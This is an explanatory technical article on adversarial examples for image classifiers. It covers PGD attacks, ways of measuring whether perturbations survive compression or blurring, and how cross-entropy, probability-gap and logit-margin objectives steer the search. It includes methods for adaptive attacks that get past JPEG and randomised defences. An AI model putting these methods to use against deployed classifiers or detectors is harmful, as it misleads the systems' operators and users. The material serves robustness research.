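# Margin-based attack objectives and whether adversarial examples survive input transformations

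## Adversarial examples, classifier scores and survival after processing

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly although a person would still recognise it. Designers of spam filters faced the problem by 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to produce such inputs for neural networks by optimisation, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025). Many of these alterations are fragile, and the classifier often returns to the right label after JPEG compression, slight blurring or resizing. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposed to remedy this by increasing the wrong class's lead over its strongest competitor, whereas earlier attacks only raised the wrong class's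 probability.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three intensities per pixel, so 3,072 numbers, which programmers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes from them one raw score for each class, the logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities that sum to one:

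$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because the softmax preserves order. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for the logits of an image $x$ and $F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x))$ for its probabilities, and much of the later literature uses this notation.

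Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An attacker who wants the output "ship" adjusts the pixels until the logits are 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 3.5 for ship. Ship now has probability 0.59 and cat 0.36, so the classifier outputs "ship". Ship is the target class, and cat is the runner-up class, meaning the highest-scoring class other than the target. The target leads the runner-up by 0.5 in logits (the logit margin) and 0.23 in probability (the probability gap). If JPEG compression then lowers the ship logit by 0.4 and raises the cat logit by 0.3, cat has the highest logit again and the attack fails.

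### Targets, distances and budgets

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label $t$, so it succeeds when $f(x') = t$, where $f(x')$ is the label given to the altered image $x'$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the condition is $f(x') \neq y$, where $y$ is the true class. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still states the conditions in this form. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, aimed at the class the network had rated least likely. Success rates are hard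 to compare when the targets were chosen by different rules.

"Slightly altered" needs a measure. Three are in common use:

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number.

The three distance measures can disagree widely. Shifting every number in the 3,072-number image by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, gives an L∞ distance of 0.03, an L0 distance of 1,024 pixels and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing only one pixel, from black to white, gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.73, but an L∞ distance of 1 and an L0 distance of 1. Two attacks with equal budgets under one measure may therefore have very unequal budgets under another, and Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly.

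With a distance in hand, an attacker can pose the problem in two ways. One is to look for the smallest change that succeeds. Szegedy's group did this in 2013, and in practice minimised a weighted sum,

$$c \cdot \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + \text{loss}(x'),$$

trying different values of the weight $c$ until they found the closest image with the desired label. The other is to fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed, and seek the best value of the objective within it. Biggio's group came close to this in the same year by seeking examples that the classifier would get wrong with maximum confidence. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget and describe the trade-off between them: pushing the loss further down gives a more confident error and tends to need a larger perturbation.

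The choice matters for survival because a search for the smallest change stops just after the label flips, when the wrong class's lead is close to zero. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, recommends maximum-confidence attacks for assessing security and minimal ones for measuring a model's sensitivity. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) also prefers maximum-confidence examples when the aim is to fool a second model, but acknowledges that they involve larger modifications. In any comparison of the two, the more confident example may therefore survive simply because it contains more perturbation.

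### How an attack searches

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss on fixed images. An attack instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed a little. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class, while a targeted attack lowers that of the target class, $-\log p_t$.

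Under an L∞ budget, the best single step uses only the sign of the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives this from a linear model. If the score is $w^\top x$, a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top \eta$. When no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the score rises most if every entry has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight. The rise is then $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, the score rises by about 4.8, more than enough to change the classification of the cat image in the example above. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score because its contributions mostly cancel. The paper applies the same step to neural networks, treating them as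 roughly linear near the image, and calls it the fast gradient sign method.

A real network bends, so one large step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues took many small ones, up to twenty steps of one intensity level each on the 0–255 scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the general form, projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an L∞ budget runs as follows:

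1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that improves the loss, using only the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget by trimming any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or left the valid range. Return to step 2.

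For a loss $L$ that the attacker wants to be low, one round is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^k)\big),$$

with $\Pi$ for the projection. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would rarely find much better solutions. Their evidence concerns the cross-entropy, however, and $L$ is open to choice. Many attacks use a difference of logits instead, and since the gradient follows whatever $L$ contains, two runs with the same budget and the same number of steps can finish at different images.

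### Counting survivors

Luo and colleagues score an attack by the share of its successes that remain successes after a transformation. Let $C(X, c)$ be 1 if the classifier assigns image $X$ to class $c$ and 0 if it does not. For test images $X_i$ with true labels $y_i$, adversarial versions $X_i^*$, targets $T_i$ and a transformation $\mathrm{Tran}$, the survival rate is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i C(X_i, y_i)\, C(X_i^*, T_i)\, C(\mathrm{Tran}(X_i^*), T_i)}{\sum_i C(X_i, y_i)\, C(X_i^*, T_i)}.$$

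The denominator counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and gave the target label afterwards. The numerator counts those for which the classifier still gives the target label after the transformation. This excludes images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway and attacks that failed before any transformation was applied.

They also make $R$ conditional on the initial attack succeeding. Suppose two attacks start from the same 1,000 correctly classified images. Attack A succeeds on 800, of which 480 survive compression; attack B succeeds on 400, of which 320 survive. B has the higher survival rate, 80% against 60%, but A produces more examples that still work after compression. B may also have succeeded mainly on easy images, which would inflate its survival rate. A fair comparison needs to report the initial success rate alongside $R$, and preferably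 compare the attacks on images where both succeeded.

The formula adapts Kurakin and colleagues' destruction rate, the fraction of adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) later used the destruction rate to show that examples built to withstand Gaussian noise also hold up better under other transformations. For targeted attacks, one minus the destruction rate can overstate how often the target label survives, because an image can lose the target label without regaining the correct one. For example, if the classifier labels an image of a cat as a ship before compression and as a dog afterward, the targeted attack has failed, but Kurakin's measure does not count the image as destroyed.

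Neither measure checks how the transformation affects the clean image. In tests from *MissClick* (2026), an attack on models that locate where to click on a screen, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered one model's accuracy on clean images from 84.20% to 79.25%. Some untargeted examples that count as surviving such processing may therefore be wrong because of the compression itself. Accidental damage seldom produces the attacker's chosen label, so it inflates targeted success much less. In the same tests, compression and a mild blur each cut targeted success below 5%.

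### Incidental processing, fixed filters and randomised defences

Some image processing is not intended as a defense. Websites compress and resize uploads, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) accounts for this practical obstacle when it tests attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. Most classifiers also require resizing because they need inputs of a fixed size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this size is 224 by 224 pixels for the widely used networks VGG19 and ResNet. Printing an image and photographing the page is another example of processing without a defensive purpose.

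A defender may apply the same operations deliberately, with fixed settings. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG compression as a filter because the format is designed to discard detail people cannot see, which should include imperceptible perturbations. A defender may also choose the operation at random for each input, as in random resizing and padding, one of the defences covered in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

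What the attacker knows about all this matters at least as much as the operation. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static attacker, who is unaware of any defence and uses existing methods, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Both have full knowledge of the classifier. (Papers sometimes call the static attacker "black-box", which is confusing, since NIST and others reserve that term for someone who knows little or nothing about the model.)

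The static attacker always optimises on the unprocessed image, without accounting for the processing. The adaptive attacker is very strong against a fixed filter $g$, because it can treat filter and classifier as a single function $f(g(x))$ and run PGD on that, using an approximate gradient where the filter has none. Against a randomised defence, the adaptive attacker knows the rule for choosing transformations but cannot predict the draw, so it has to find an image that works for most draws. The standard method is to average over sampled transformations, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). With incidental processing, the attacker may know that a site uses JPEG but not the quality setting, or that a camera is involved but not the angle.

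Including the processing step in the attack can greatly increase its success rate. *DRIFT* (2026), an attack that places a patch in the view of a robot-control model, succeeded 2% of the time against JPEG compression at quality 50 when its PGD loop left out the compression, and 28.7% when the loop included it. Adaptive attacks do better still against image classifiers. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet50 through JPEG compression and reduced its accuracy to 5.19% at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. Some transformations force the attacker to distort the image more. When He and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to one bit per pixel, their adaptive attack still succeeded on every image, but the average L2 distance rose from 1.38 to 3.86. A 3-by-3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, did not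 increase the distance.

### A larger lead at equal budget

In an early experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence survived being photographed better under one attack and worse under two others. The researchers printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone and measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that are no longer misclassified afterward. They did this first for 102 randomly chosen images and then for 102 that the network had misclassified with a probability of at least 0.8. At that threshold the runner-up can have a probability of at most 0.2, so the probability gap is at least 0.6 and the logit margin at least $\ln 4$, about 1.4. For the single-step fast method at a budget of 16 intensity levels, the destruction rate was 12.5% in the random batch and 5.1% in the confident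 one. It rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the untargeted method of many small steps, and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the version aimed at the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle pixel patterns that a photograph destroys.

The batches were small and contained different images, and selecting confident examples afterwards is not the same as optimising for a lead from the start. Still, the result shows that confidence does not guarantee survival. A higher survival rate for a margin-based attack would not prove much by itself either, because the attack may have used a larger perturbation, taken more gradient steps or known about the transformation. Cinà and colleagues found that even two implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. A better test would compare attacks with the same perturbation budget,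 computing effort and knowledge of the processing, to see whether the one whose objective produces a larger lead over the runner-up survives more often.

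## What target probability, probability gap and logit margin each reward

An attack objective condenses all of a classifier's outputs into one number, which the search then pushes up or down. Write $t$ for the target class, $r$ for the runner-up class and $K$ for the number of classes. Three common objectives for a targeted attack are:

- the cross-entropy of the target, $-\log P_t$, which the attack minimises;
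- the probability gap, $g = P_t - P_r$, which the attack maximises;
- the logit margin, $m = z_t - z_r$, which the attack maximises.

All three objectives are among the seven that Carlini and Wagner tried when designing their attack. The runner-up can change from one step of the search to the next. The gap and the margin are both positive exactly when the attack succeeds. No single cross-entropy value marks success, because success can begin at different values of $P_t$ for different images.

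### Cross-entropy as a softened margin

Only the target's probability appears in the cross-entropy, but that probability depends on every logit. Substituting the softmax formula gives

$$-\log P_t = \log \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j}}{e^{z_t}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j - z_t}\Big).$$

Now let $s$ be the target's logit minus the "log-sum-exp" of all the others:

$$s = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}.$$

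The sum in the previous line is then $e^{-s}$, so

$$-\log P_t = \log(1 + e^{-s}).$$

The right-hand side falls as $s$ rises, so minimising the target's cross-entropy, maximising its probability and maximising $s$ are the same task. Rearranging gives $s = \log\frac{P_t}{1 - P_t}$, the log-odds of the target.

The quantity $s$ closely resembles the logit margin $m$, but uses the log-sum-exp in place of the runner-up's logit. The two are close because exponentials exaggerate differences, so the largest logit dominates the sum. In the earlier example with logits of 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 3.5 for ship, the log-sum-exp of cat and dog is 3.13, only slightly above cat's 3.0. With ship as the target, $s$ is 0.37 and $m$ is 0.5.

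How far apart can they be? A sum of $K-1$ positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K-1$ times as large. Taking logarithms gives

$$z_r \;\leq\; \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j} \;\leq\; z_r + \log(K-1),$$

an inequality that *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) states for log-sum-exp functions in general. Subtracting each part from $z_t$ yields

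$$m - \log(K-1) \;\leq\; s \;\leq\; m.$$

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, prove the same bound with the true class in place of the target. They wanted to make networks harder to attack, and they replaced the margin with its log-sum-exp version partly because the margin's gradient can jump when a different class becomes the runner-up. They call this version, $-s$ in the notation above, the soft logit margin loss.

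Maximising $P_t$ already maximises a softened margin, so the contrast that Luo and colleagues draw with earlier attacks is less sharp than it sounds. Because $m \geq s$, a target probability of 0.9 guarantees a logit margin of at least 2.20, and 0.99 guarantees at least 4.60.

At a given target probability, the logit margin can vary by up to $\log(K-1)$, the slack in the bound, which is 2.20 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. An objective that uses the runner-up directly can make a difference only within that range.

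### The margin as a ratio of probabilities

The logit margin can also be written without logits. When one softmax probability is divided by another, the common denominator cancels, which leaves $P_t / P_r = e^{z_t - z_r}$ and hence

$$m = \log \frac{P_t}{P_r}.$$

The probability gap is the difference between two probabilities, and the logit margin is the logarithm of their ratio. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the margin objective for untargeted attacks is therefore the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, one that raises the strongest wrong class and one that lowers the true class. For a targeted attack, the split is $m = (-\log P_r) - (-\log P_t)$, so maximising the margin lowers the target's cross-entropy and raises the runner-up's.

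Two more identities help in comparing the objectives. Since $P_r = P_t e^{-m}$, the gap equals

$$g = P_t\,(1 - e^{-m}),$$

so it depends on both the target's probability and the margin. And if $q = P_r/(1 - P_t)$ is the runner-up's share of the probability that the target does not have, then

$$m = s - \log q.$$

The share $q$ is 1 when the runner-up holds all the remaining probability and $1/(K-1)$ when the other classes split it evenly. The cross-entropy determines $s$ but not $q$.

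### Ten classes, one target probability

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.6 on each of two adversarial images. On the first, the other nine classes share the remaining 0.4 evenly, at 0.044 each. On the second, one rival class has 0.38 and the other eight have 0.0025 each. Luo and colleagues illustrate their own objective with a similar pair, both at 0.6. The table adds two images with a target probability of 0.999 and the remainder split in the same two ways, evenly on one and with 95% going to a single rival on the other.

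| Target probability | Rest of the probability | Cross-entropy | Probability gap | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | spread evenly | 0.511 | 0.556 | 2.60 |
| 0.6 | one rival at 0.38 | 0.511 | 0.220 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | spread evenly | 0.001 | 0.99889 | 9.10 |
| 0.999 | one rival at 0.00095 | 0.001 | 0.99805 | 6.96 |

At a target probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy is identical for both images, so minimising it does not favour either one. The gap and the margin are both much higher for the evenly spread image. The bound on $s$ cannot be tightened, because that image meets it exactly, with an $s$ of 0.41, or $2.60 - \log 9$.

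In the image with the rival at 0.38, moving 0.01 of probability from the rival to one of the minor classes leaves the cross-entropy at 0.511 but raises the gap from 0.22 to 0.23 and the margin from 0.457 to 0.483. Moving the 0.01 from the minor classes to the target instead improves all three objectives, lowering the cross-entropy to 0.494 and raising the gap to 0.23 and the margin to 0.473. The gap rises equally in both cases, but the margin rises more when the rival loses probability, because the rival has the smaller probability and the same absolute change alters it by a larger proportion.

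A step that improves one objective can also worsen another. Suppose an attack starts from an image with a target probability of 0.5 and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, which gives a gap of 0.44 and a margin of 2.20. If a step takes it to the image with 0.6 for the target and 0.38 for one rival, the cross-entropy improves from 0.69 to 0.51, but the gap halves and the margin falls to 0.46.

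At a target probability of 0.999, the probability gap barely distinguishes the two images. Its values differ by only 0.00084, compared with 0.336 at a target probability of 0.6, because both are close to the maximum of 1. The logit margins still differ by 2.15, as they did at 0.6, because the difference depends only on the runner-up's share $q$, which is the same in both pairs. The margin also has no upper limit. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a study of targeted attacks that transfer to other models, reports that the margin grows quickly under cross-entropy and then levels off because the gradient shrinks.

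The drawback of the margin's lack of a ceiling is that its size depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit of a network doubles every margin without changing any label. On the evenly spread image, it would raise the margin from 2.60 to 5.21 and the target probability from 0.6 to 0.95. Margins on different networks are therefore not comparable. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), one of the objectives that Xie and colleagues compare, removes this dependence by dividing the margin by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits.

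### Why the distinction needs a third class

With only two classes, the runner-up is the only other class and holds all of the remaining probability. The log-sum-exp of one logit is that logit, so $s = m$, and the slack $\log(K-1)$ is zero. The three objectives become

$$-\log P_t = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad g = \frac{1 - e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m.$$

As the logit margin $m$ rises, the cross-entropy falls and the probability gap grows. All three objectives therefore rank any set of images in the same order, and an attack that found the exact optimum within its budget would find the same image with any of them. Their slopes differ, so a search with a limited number of steps may progress at different speeds depending on the objective.

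The same equivalence holds approximately with more classes when one rival takes nearly all of the remaining probability. In the table's second row, for example, $s$ is 0.41 and $m$ is 0.46. If an attacker wants a truck labelled as a car and "bus" is the only other plausible answer, they would gain little by switching from cross-entropy to margin. The potential gain is larger when several classes compete and the attack can divide the remaining probability among them in different ways.

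### How an untargeted attack can keep the wrong image

An untargeted attack seeks a high cross-entropy for the true class, $-\log P_y$. A high value means that this class has a low probability, but not necessarily that another class has a higher one.

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two altered versions of the same photograph from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25% and its strongest rival 20.24%, with the rest spread over the other eight classes, so the classifier is still right. In the second, the true class has 34.74% and the rival 57.45%, so the classifier is wrong. Yet the cross-entropy is higher for the first version (1.196) than for the second (1.057), so an attack that kept the version with the higher loss would discard the one that fools the classifier.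 The rival's logit minus the true class's logit ranks the two correctly, at −0.40 for the first and +0.50 for the second.

The problem becomes more extreme as the number of classes grows. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, compares two sets of class probabilities in which the first class is the true one:

$$A = \big(\tfrac{1}{K} + \epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K} - \epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{K}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{K}\big), \qquad B = \big(\tfrac{1}{2} - \epsilon,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,\; 0, \dots, 0\big).$$

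Here $\epsilon$ is a small number, not a perturbation budget. The classifier is right in case A and wrong in case B. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the true class has probability 0.11 in A and 0.49 in B, which gives cross-entropies of 2.21 and 0.71. As $K$ grows and $\epsilon$ shrinks, the loss in A increases without limit while the loss in B stays near 0.69. Robey concludes that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will always choose A. That holds only if there are at least three classes and $\epsilon$ is below $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{2K}$, which is 0.2 for ten classes.

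These comparisons leave open whether an attack would ever face such a choice, since an attacker picks among perturbed images and not among arbitrary lists of probabilities. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, the paper behind that chapter of the thesis, answer with a classifier small enough to solve exactly. It has two inputs and three classes, with logits

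$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1.$$

The starting input $(0, -1)$ has logits $(1, 0, 0)$, and its correct class is 1. The attacker may move the input by an L2 distance of at most 0.8. Maximising the cross-entropy changes only $x_2$ and ends at $(0, -0.2)$, where the logits are $(0.2, 0, 0)$ and the classifier still predicts class 1. Maximising the margin changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ by equal amounts and ends at logits of about $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$, where the classifier predicts class 3.

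Any change to $x_1$ raises the logit of one of the two wrong classes and lowers the other's by the same amount. The cross-entropy depends on the sum of their exponentials, which a small change in $x_1$ barely alters, so lowering the true class's logit increases the loss more. The margin depends only on the larger of the two wrong logits, so changing $x_1$ affects it as much as changing $x_2$ does. More steps or random restarts would not help the cross-entropy attack, because it has already reached the best possible value of its objective.

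Robey and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack can raise the cross-entropy without raising the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on this error, so lowering it in training forces the error down, but raising it in an attack need not push the error up. The margin avoids this problem because its sign shows whether an attack succeeds. If the largest margin of any wrong class over the true one, across all permitted perturbations, is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

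That guarantee assumes the attacker finds the maximum. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows that a gradient search on the untargeted margin can miss it even when the classifier is linear. Suppose moving the input left makes class 2 overtake the true class, while moving it right strengthens class 1 but never enough to overtake the true class. A search that starts on the right keeps moving right and stops at the edge of the allowed perturbation without finding an error. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, PGD with two restarts found an existing error 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class was within reach. Running one search per wrong class, each on the difference between that class's logit and the true class's, always found the error. Robey and colleagues' attack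 also runs one margin search per wrong class.

In practice, the choice of loss often matters less than these constructed cases suggest. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and margin perform about equally well on most models, with margin slightly ahead on some. Liu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same improved version of PGD, using cross-entropy and then DLR, with 1,000 steps in total for each. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, switching to DLR raised the error rate from 49.61% to 52.86% on one network, but only from 47.04% to 47.08% on another. On the second network, at an L2 budget of 1.0, the switch lowered the error rate from 75.12% to 74.22%. Some of these differences may come from the two losses' gradients, so they do not isolate the effect of misalignment.

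Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, calculate the range of losses that right and wrong answers share. If the classifier is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. The cross-entropy of a right answer can get arbitrarily close to $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes, when all the classes are nearly tied. A loss between those values can therefore come from either a right or a wrong answer, and both of Liu's images fall in that range.

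In their main theorems, Le and colleagues compare classifiers instead of images. An attacker may distribute a total amount of perturbation across a dataset, and each classifier's score is the highest average loss the attacker can cause. They prove that this score always ranks classifiers by their error rate only if the loss takes one value for every right answer and a higher one for every wrong answer, apart from an adjustment for each label. Neither the cross-entropy nor the margin meets this condition.

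The sign of the margin shows whether a single image is misclassified, but an average margin also depends on the size of each margin, so it can be misleading. For example, if one classifier gets all of 100 images right by a margin of 0.01, and another gets 99 wrong by 0.001 and one right by 10, the average lead of the wrong class is −0.01 for the first and about −0.10 for the second. The second classifier therefore appears harder to fool, although it is far less accurate. For the same reason, a high average margin over a batch of adversarial images does not establish that most of them succeed.

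### What a target probability guarantees

A targeted attacker minimises a cross-entropy, so the misalignment argument does not carry over unchanged to targeted attacks. When a targeted attack fails, at least one other class has a probability as high as the target's, so $P_t$ is at most 0.5 and the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$. A cross-entropy below $\log 2$ therefore guarantees success. As in training a network, the optimisation pushes down an upper bound on failure.

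A target probability above 0.5 guarantees success. Success is also possible at any lower probability above $1/K$, but not below $1/K$, since the highest of $K$ probabilities cannot be lower than their average. With ten classes, a target probability between 0.1 and 0.5 may therefore mean success or failure. At 0.45 the attack fails if another class has 0.50, and at 0.30 it succeeds if the other nine classes have about 0.08 each. Cross-entropy is lower in the failed case (0.80) than in the successful one (1.20). If the perturbation budget is too small to bring the target above 0.5, a targeted attack that minimises cross-entropy can therefore fail even though another perturbation within the budget would have succeeded.

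One of Carlini and Wagner's seven candidate objectives, $\max(0.5 - P_t,\, 0)$, reaches zero once the target's probability meets the 0.5 threshold. They wanted each candidate to be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the target. This one does not meet that condition when there are more than two classes, since the successful image with a target probability of 0.30 still has a value of 0.20. An attack that used it would keep altering an image that the classifier already assigns to the target.

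When the target probability is above 0.5, the attack has succeeded, but the cross-entropy does not determine how far the target leads. On a ten-class problem, a target probability of 0.6 allows any logit margin from 0.41 to 2.60, and 0.9 allows any from 2.20 to 4.39. Because these ranges overlap, an image with a higher target probability can have a smaller margin. If an image has a target probability of 0.9 and a single rival holds the other 0.1, its logit margin is 2.20. An image at 0.6 with the rest spread evenly has a larger margin, 2.60. The probability gap ranks these two images in the same order as the cross-entropy does, since it is 0.80 for the first and 0.56 for the second. The gap and the logit margin are therefore positive for the same images but can rank successful images differently.

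## How the objective steers the search for an adversarial example

A gradient-based attack follows the local gradient of its objective, so two objectives with the same best image can still lead the search to different images. The gradient's direction determines how the pixels change relative to one another, while its size is used by some attacks and discarded by others. Several well-known failures of cross-entropy come from the gradient's size alone.

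### The three gradients

All three objectives depend on the pixels only through the logits. By the chain rule, each gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the logits' own gradients, $\nabla z_j$, and the objectives differ only in the weights. Let $q_j = P_j/(1-P_t)$ be class $j$'s share of the probability that the target does not have. To lower the target's cross-entropy, an attack moves the image along

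$$\nabla \log P_t = (1-P_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla z_j\Big).$$

The bracket is the gradient of the softened margin $s$. It raises the target's logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. The factor $1-P_t$ affects only the size. The logit margin has no such factor, and its gradient leaves out every class except the target and the runner-up:

$$\nabla m = \nabla z_t - \nabla z_r.$$

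The gradient of the probability gap is more complicated:

$$\nabla g = P_t(1-g)\nabla z_t - P_r(1+g)\nabla z_r - g\sum_{j \neq t,r} P_j \nabla z_j.$$

While the target class is less probable than the leading class, $g$ is negative and the last term raises the logits of the remaining classes. This narrows the gap because raising those logits reduces the probabilities of the leader and the target by the same proportion, so the leader loses more. Once the target leads, the same term lowers those logits.

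With two classes, all three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. The table gives the size of each slope with respect to the logit margin.

| Logit margin | Target probability | Cross-entropy | Probability gap | Logit margin objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.00009 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 1 |

The gap is nearly flat whenever the classifier is confident in either the original class or the target. Raising the margin from −10 to −9 improves the gap by less than 0.0002. A targeted cross-entropy attack starts with a strong gradient that fades after the attack succeeds. In an untargeted attack, the gradient is scaled by $1-P_y$, where $y$ is the true class, so it is weakest at the start, when the classifier labels the image correctly with high confidence. The fading of the targeted gradient matters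 more for survival after processing, because it happens when the attack could be increasing the target's lead.

### Signed steps and rounding

PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient, so multiplying the gradient by a positive number, even one as small as 0.00005, doesn't change the step. With two classes and unlimited numerical precision, signed PGD would take identical steps with all three objectives. With more classes, the steps can differ because the objectives weight the logits differently. In the earlier example with logits of 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 3.5 for ship, a cross-entropy attack aimed at "ship" puts 88% of its downward weight on cat and 12% on dog, while the logit margin puts all of it on cat.

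Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. When the target's log-odds exceed about 17, its probability is within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 and is rounded to exactly 1. The weight on the target's logit, $1-P_t$, is then zero. The weights on the other classes' logits stay nonzero for longer, because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1. The attack therefore still lowers the other logits but no longer raises the target's, which changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. When the log-odds reach roughly 90 to 100, the remaining weights round to zero too. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so the image stops changing.

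### Seven objectives on handwritten digits

To compare their seven candidate objectives, Carlini and Wagner minimised the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times the objective, without using signed steps. The distance term could therefore outweigh an objective with a small gradient. For each of 1,000 instances from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they searched for the best $c$ in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each. The table shows the results for one of their three ways of keeping pixels in the valid range. "Smoothed" means that a soft curve replaces the cut-off at zero.

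| Objective | Success, random target | Mean L2 | Success, hardest target | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Shifted cross-entropy | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| Target probability up to 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Probability gap | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Smoothed probability gap | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| Logit margin | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
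| Smoothed logit margin | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The mean distortions include only successful attacks. The probability gap succeeded on only 18% of the hardest targets, presumably the easier ones among them, so its mean distortion there looks low. With another way of handling the pixel range, its success rate on random targets rose to 74%, but its mean distortion rose to 15.06, compared with 3.41 for the logit margin.

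Carlini and Wagner use $c$ to explain the differences. For the image to change at all, $c$ times the gradient of the objective must outweigh the distance term. If the gradient is tiny at the original image, $c$ has to be enormous. But the gradient grows exponentially as the image approaches the target class, so with the same $c$ the search moves quickly towards the target without keeping the distance small. For the objective that raises the target's probability to 0.5, the average $c$ was about a million. The logit margin avoids this problem because the target's logit changes almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, so one value of $c$ works along the whole path.

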